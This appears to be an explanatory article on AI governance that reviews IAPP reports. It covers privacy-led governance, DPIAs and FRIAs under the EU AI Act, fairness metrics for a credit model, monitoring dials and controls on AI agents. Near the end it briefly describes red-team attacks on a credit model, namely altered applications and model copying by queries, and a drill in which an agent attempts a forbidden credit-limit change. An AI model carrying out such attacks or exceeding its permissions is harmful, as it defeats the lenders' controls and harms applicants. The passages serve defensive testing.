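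AdExchanger later reported, mistakenly, that 67% of companies give privacy the primary responsibility for AI governance, when the survey figure was 22%. The mistake probably comes from a caption for the confidence figure in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025), which mentions organizations "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function".

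### Mastercard and IBM

The case studies in the 2025 report show better than the percentages how companies build on a privacy program. At Mastercard, for example, the privacy and data strategy teams began working together on AI while preparing for the GDPR, almost five years before the company combined them into a central AI governance program in 2022.

Mastercard now screens AI projects from every department and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or its reputation. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair. The core team includes data scientists and lawyers, and it calls in other experts as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer.

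IBM gave responsibility for AI governance to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office extended the system it had built to track privacy assessments and GDPR compliance. Technical specialists adapted the software, and lawyers studied current and upcoming rules to decide which questions to include in the AI assessments. IBM also placed compliance specialists in its business units, while a separate AI Ethics Board decides policy.

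According to the IAPP, IBM's transition was smooth because it reused its privacy tools. The case study gives no costs, error rates or examples of projects that the process stopped, so the results are hard to judge. IBM and Mastercard had large privacy operations to start from and hired or borrowed technical experts. A company with one privacy lawyer could copy Mastercard's screening step fairly cheaply, but not the rest.

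Cohere, which develops AI models, instead has a Responsible Machine Learning team that combines specialists in model safety, security and data with legal and policy staff. This suits a provider, whose hardest questions concern how the model behaves.

### Privacy teams since 2024

Privacy teams have taken on much of the new work of AI governance. According to the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report* (2024), 69% of chief privacy officers had acquired additional responsibility for it, and 55% of privacy professionals worked in functions with such responsibilities.

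The IAPP's own view has moved toward a broader structure. It received more than 600 responses to a 74-question survey of its members between April and June 2025. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) warn in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* that separate approaches to privacy, AI and cybersecurity may not be enough for risks that cross all three. In 2026 Casovan told AdExchanger that there was still no consistent model. Some organizations add AI to their privacy staff's duties, while in others the privacy lead has moved almost entirely to AI and someone else has taken over privacy.

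Capacity may now be a bigger obstacle than the choice of team. ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that 65% considered their jobs more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress was the rapid evolution of technology, which 71% named, up from 63% a year before.

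ISACA (2026) found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five. Half of respondents expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months, and 22% expected an increase. The 2024 report recommends reuse partly because it causes little disruption, but a team of five that takes on an AI inventory, vendor checks and new assessments will need more people or have to drop other work.

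## Assessing an AI system and choosing controls

After an organization has listed its AI systems and put people in charge of them, it still has to find out how each system could do harm. The IAPP report divides this work into four stages of a system's life cycle. During planning, a team documents the system's purpose and the laws that apply to it. During design, it gathers data and checks their quality. During development, it chooses an algorithm, trains the model and tests it. Deployment starts with a pilot and continues with monitoring for as long as the system is in use.

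In a hypothetical example, a bank in the EU buys a model to score personal loan applications. The vendor does most of the design and development, so for those stages the bank has to examine the vendor's evidence and run some tests of its own.

### Planning the purchase

The report advises buyers to check both the vendor and the product. The bank would ask for the product's technical specifications, user guides, conformity assessment and any impact assessments. The report also suggests contract terms that match the vendor's security practices to the buyer's, provide for regular security assessments or audits, and limit the vendor's access to what it needs to provide its service.

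A purchasing department could use these terms almost unchanged, but they cover only security. The bank would also want the right to test the model on its own applicants, advance notice of changes to the model, and help from the vendor when an applicant challenges a decision.

Andrew Gamino-Cheong of Trustible advises organizations in the report to assess risk at several points, starting with the proposal, but to leave the full impact assessment until the model is complete and its developer has evaluated it. Safeguards are easier to build in early, but a system's effects are hard to judge without details of the finished version. The bank could therefore do a short assessment before inviting bids, which might rule out scoring people by their social media posts, and a full one after choosing a model and seeing test results.

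The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing it covers, so this advice needs a caveat. A vendor that trains a model on loan records processes personal data long before the model is finished. A bank that sends old applications to a vendor for a trial is also processing personal data.

### The two impact assessments

The bank must carry out a DPIA because it evaluates people's finances by automated means, and the results can seriously affect them. From 2 December 2027, when Article 27 of the EU AI Act starts to apply to credit scoring, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

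| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The organization that decides why and how to process personal data, if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people | Public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most Annex III systems; any deployer of AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| When | Before the processing | Before the first use, with updates when the facts change |
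| Contents | The processing and its purpose; whether it is necessary and proportionate; risks to people's rights and freedoms; safeguards | The process in which the deployer will use the system; how long and how often; the groups it may affect; specific risks of harm to them; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints |

Many deployers of high-risk systems don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). For example, a private retailer that uses a recruitment tool needs one only if it provides a public service.

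The two assessments overlap on risks and safeguards. In its DPIA, the bank might describe the risk that an outdated debt record leads to a wrongful refusal. In the FRIA, it would add that it will score every loan application for three years, that young people and recent migrants with short credit histories face the greatest risk, and that a named team can reverse a refusal. Only the DPIA requires the bank to assess whether it needs all this data.

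According to the IAPP report, where the DPIA and the FRIA overlap, a deployer need only cover the point in its DPIA. The original Act was stricter and required the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, allows the deployer to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The bank therefore need not write the same analysis twice, but its FRIA must still show where each answer is.

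The report also omits that the EU AI Act requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the FRIA's results, and to fill in and submit a template that the EU's AI Office has to produce. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's impact assessment. Apart from these gaps, the report's lists of what an assessment should contain are among its most usable pages, since a bank could use each item as a heading in its own assessment.

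### Checking the data and the documents

For data quality, the IAPP report names four basic measures: accuracy, completeness, validity and consistency. FTI's Dera Nevin adds timeliness and uniqueness in a quotation. For the loan records behind the credit model, they lead to questions such as these:

| Measure | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do recorded incomes match payslips? |
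| Completeness | Are any fields, or any groups of applicants, missing? |
| Validity | Are all dates and amounts in a format the model can use? |
| Consistency | Does "default" mean 90 days late in every source? |
| Timeliness | Do the loans predate a sharp rise in interest rates? |
| Uniqueness | Does any loan appear twice? |

Completeness is a particular problem in lending because a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model trained only on approved loans therefore has little information about the kinds of applicants whom earlier loan officers turned away, and its own refusals leave more outcomes unknown. The report describes a similar feedback loop, in which a loan algorithm learns from its own biased rejections of women, but doesn't mention the missing repayment outcomes.

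The bank also has to ask whether good data suit the purpose. Accurate records from one country's mortgage market may be of little use for assessing personal loans in another. The report's definitions are clear enough for a first review but set no tolerances, so the bank must decide how many missing incomes to accept.

In the report, a data label is a document that explains how a developer collected a dataset, why they chose it and how they used it. (In machine learning, "label" more often means the correct answer attached to a training example, such as "repaid".) A model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs under different conditions, including for different groups of people. A system card describes the whole system, which for the bank includes the model, the fraud check, the cut-off score and the loan officer.

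The report warns that cards can be too simple for experts and too technical for everyone else, that developers have to update them, and that too much detail can help attackers. Its main example is a set of 22 system cards from Meta, which cover what each system does, how it works, how users can customize what they see and how AI delivers content. That information suits people who want to know why a post appeared in their feed, but a bank needs error rates and should ask for them separately for each group and loan type. The report includes no template for a lender.

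### Choosing a measure of fairness

The report advises organizations to decide what they mean by fairness before they choose a test for bias. In its hiring example, fairness could mean screening equal numbers of men and women or picking the strongest résumés regardless of gender. The report doesn't name a metric for the second definition or set a threshold for either.

A hypothetical example for the bank shows why the choice matters. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and 300 in group A and 200 in group B would repay a loan. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and nobody else.

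| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 200 |
| Approved | 240 | 160 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 48% | 32% |

The model passes a test of "equal opportunity", which compares approval rates among people who would repay. It fails a test of "demographic parity", which compares approval rates among all applicants. The bank can't fix this by making the model more accurate. If *r* is the share of a group that would repay, *a* the approval rate among those people and *b* the approval rate among the rest, the group's overall approval rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, the gap between their overall rates is

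(*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*a* − *b*) = (0.6 − 0.4)(0.8 − 0) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

The gap disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or if *a* equals *b*, in which case the model is useless for telling good risks from bad ones.

The bank would have to approve 80 more people in group B to equalize overall approval rates at 48%. Only 40 of the people it refused in that group would repay, so at least 40 of the new loans would default. Alternatively, it could cut group A's approvals to 160. It would then refuse 80 more people who would have repaid, and approve only 53% of the group A applicants who would repay, compared with 80% in group B.

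Equal opportunity is easier to defend if the repayment figures are sound. The case for demographic parity is stronger if group B repays less often because lenders have charged it higher interest, since the model would then perpetuate an old disadvantage. The bank can observe overall approval rates straight away, but it can't observe the 80% directly because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

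Neither measure shows whether the model is lawful. In the report, Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford advises readers to pick fairness tests that fit the discrimination law where they operate, so the bank needs legal as well as statistical advice. It also needs a large enough pilot. The margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 6 points with 500 applicants per group but about 19 points with 50, so a pilot of the smaller size could easily miss a real difference.

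### Testing for bias without collecting too much

To compare ethnic groups, the bank needs data that a loan decision doesn't require, so bias testing conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimization. The IAPP report suggests three ways around this conflict but doesn't discuss the drawback of each.

The bank could ask applicants for the data and their consent, but people who need a loan may feel unable to refuse, and those who do refuse may differ from the rest. It could use proxies, such as guessing ethnicity from surnames, but wrong guesses make the comparison less accurate and can hide a real gap. Or it could buy the data from a broker, but it would then acquire sensitive information about people who never gave it to the bank.

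The bank could instead rely on the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Union let deployers process sensitive data for bias testing because their actions can also cause bias. Besides the limits on necessity, sharing and retention, the text on EUR-Lex requires the bank to control and document access, record why other data would not be enough, and use protections such as pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.

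Because the bank can't let other parties access the data, it may have to run the test itself and show an outside auditor only the totals. Tests by sex or age are simpler, since the GDPR doesn't class either as a special category of data. The amendment also states that it doesn't oblige deployers to test for bias.

### The cost of not testing

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows why a deployer should test anyway. According to the IAPP report, Rite Aid used facial recognition to deter theft without first assessing whether the system was accurate or biased. It recorded thousands of false-match alerts, and the commission found that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were more likely to be harmed.

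In December 2023 the commission barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. It also ordered the company to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms used for the surveillance. If Rite Aid returns to the technology after the ban, it must follow a governance plan set out in the order. A pilot on photographs of known people could have revealed many of the false matches before staff acted on them. The case shows that a company that buys a system is still responsible for checking it, though it doesn't give a European bank an error rate to stay below.

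### Running the model

The report recommends a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees the system's decisions. It also warns that people tend to trust automated outputs too readily and can bring their own biases back into the process. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out more specific duties. A deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

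The bank could check whether oversight works by recording how often loan officers overrule the score. If they accept 5,000 scores in a row, either the model is excellent or the officers aren't checking its scores. The bank could then have officers decide a sample of cases without seeing the score and compare the results.

Red teaming helps find weaknesses that a deliberate attack could exploit. For a credit model, testers might check whether small false changes to an application turn a refusal into an approval, or whether someone could copy the model by sending it many queries. The report explains these attacks well, but it doesn't cover how often to test, who should do it or which results should delay a launch. The bank will probably need the vendor's cooperation to run these tests, which is another reason to settle testing rights in the contract.

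Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, contributes the report's most practical account of monitoring. She compares it to an airplane cockpit. An auditor works out how a system could harm people, then builds a "dial" for each kind of failure with a "redline" at which somebody must step in. The bank's dials might look like this, with redlines that are only illustrations:

| Failure | Dial | Redline | Time until a problem shows |
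|---|---|---|---|
| Income data stop arriving | Applications without an income | More than 2% | Hours |
| One group loses out | Lower approval rate divided by the higher one | Below 0.6 | Weeks |
| The model misjudges repayment | Approved loans more than 90 days late | More than 4% | At least three months |

Dominique Shelton Leipzig of Mayer Brown, another of the report's commentators, calls for testing and monitoring high-risk uses every second of every day. The last column shows why the bank can't fully do this. It can monitor its data feed continuously, but it has to wait months to learn whether the model assessed borrowers correctly.

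Monitoring a model is of little use unless the bank has planned what to do when a measure passes its limit. The report recommends an incident plan but doesn't set out the steps. The European Commission page gives some of them for high-risk systems. If the bank has reason to think using the model as instructed puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must suspend the model and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The bank therefore needs a way to process loans by hand while the model is off.

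Complaints can reveal errors that no metric measures, such as a debt recorded against the wrong person. The report's example is OpenAI's channel for users to report problems. At the bank, though, the users are loan officers, while applicants have the most reason to complain. Under the Act, the bank will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A refusal letter could do this and name a person who can correct the record.

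### What outside assurance can establish

The methods of third-party assurance in the report's final part answer different questions, and outsiders don't carry out all of them.

| Method | Who does it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A specialist firm | How the model performed on certain data by a certain measure | Results for other applicants |
| Conformity assessment | For credit scoring, the provider | That the provider has checked the system against the Act | Whether an outsider would agree |
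| Impact assessment | The provider for the data and model, the deployer for the use | Whom the system might harm and what safeguards are planned | Whether the safeguards work |
| Audit | An independent auditor | Whether evidence supports particular claims at the time | Anything outside its scope, and later changes |
| Certification | A certification body | That a system, a management process or a person met a standard | For a process or a person, how this model performs |

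The entry for conformity assessment is the easiest to misread, because the term can suggest an independent review. For credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 43* page specifies internal control, which involves no outside body. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. A declaration of conformity is therefore the provider's own statement, and a bank that receives one should still test the model or hire someone to do so. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, so the bank should ask which version the declaration covers.

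The 2024 report noted that AI auditing had no formal practice like the one in financial services. The field has since become more organized. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), Casovan describes detailed conference sessions on the European quality management standard EN 18286 and emerging rules for independent auditors. A vendor's compliance with EN 18286 would be good evidence of an orderly development process, but the bank would still have to find out how well the model scores its own applicants.

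### Safety and AI agents

The report's chapter on AI safety offers deployers much less than its pages on impact assessments. Its main suggestions come from OpenAI: prompt engineering (wording instructions so that a generative model behaves as intended), usage policies and user reports. The measures it cites from Microsoft and Meta, and the guidance from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, are mostly for companies that build models or run large platforms. Prompt engineering wouldn't help with the bank's credit model, which takes no prompts. Staff can still use a chatbot in ways that a usage policy forbids.

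Practitioners now ask deployers for more specific controls. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* (2026), an opinion piece about an IAPP conference that October, Ivan Houlihan of the Irish investment agency IDA Ireland recommends that each use of AI have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. He also recommends that organizations keep enough records to reconstruct decisions.

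Houlihan also covers AI agents, systems that can take actions such as retrieving customer records or changing account settings. The 2024 report mentions agents only in connection with SafeLife, a research benchmark. By December 2026, Casovan was recommending Canadian technical guidelines on containing agents.

Suppose the bank's vendor adds an agent that can request documents from applicants and change credit limits. The bank approved a scoring model, so its original vendor check may not cover much of what the agent does. Houlihan advises organizations to make someone responsible for deciding when to reassess a service, and to ask what data a new agent can access, how long the vendor keeps that data and whether the vendor trains models on it. The bank would also have to update its FRIA if the agent changes how the bank handles applications or who could be harmed.

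Houlihan recommends giving the agent defined permissions, monitoring it, and assigning a person with the authority and ability to stop its actions. The bank could let the agent request documents but require a loan officer to approve any change to a credit limit. Houlihan has no data on how well such controls work. The bank can test them in an exercise, though, by having the agent attempt a forbidden change and timing how long staff take to shut it down.
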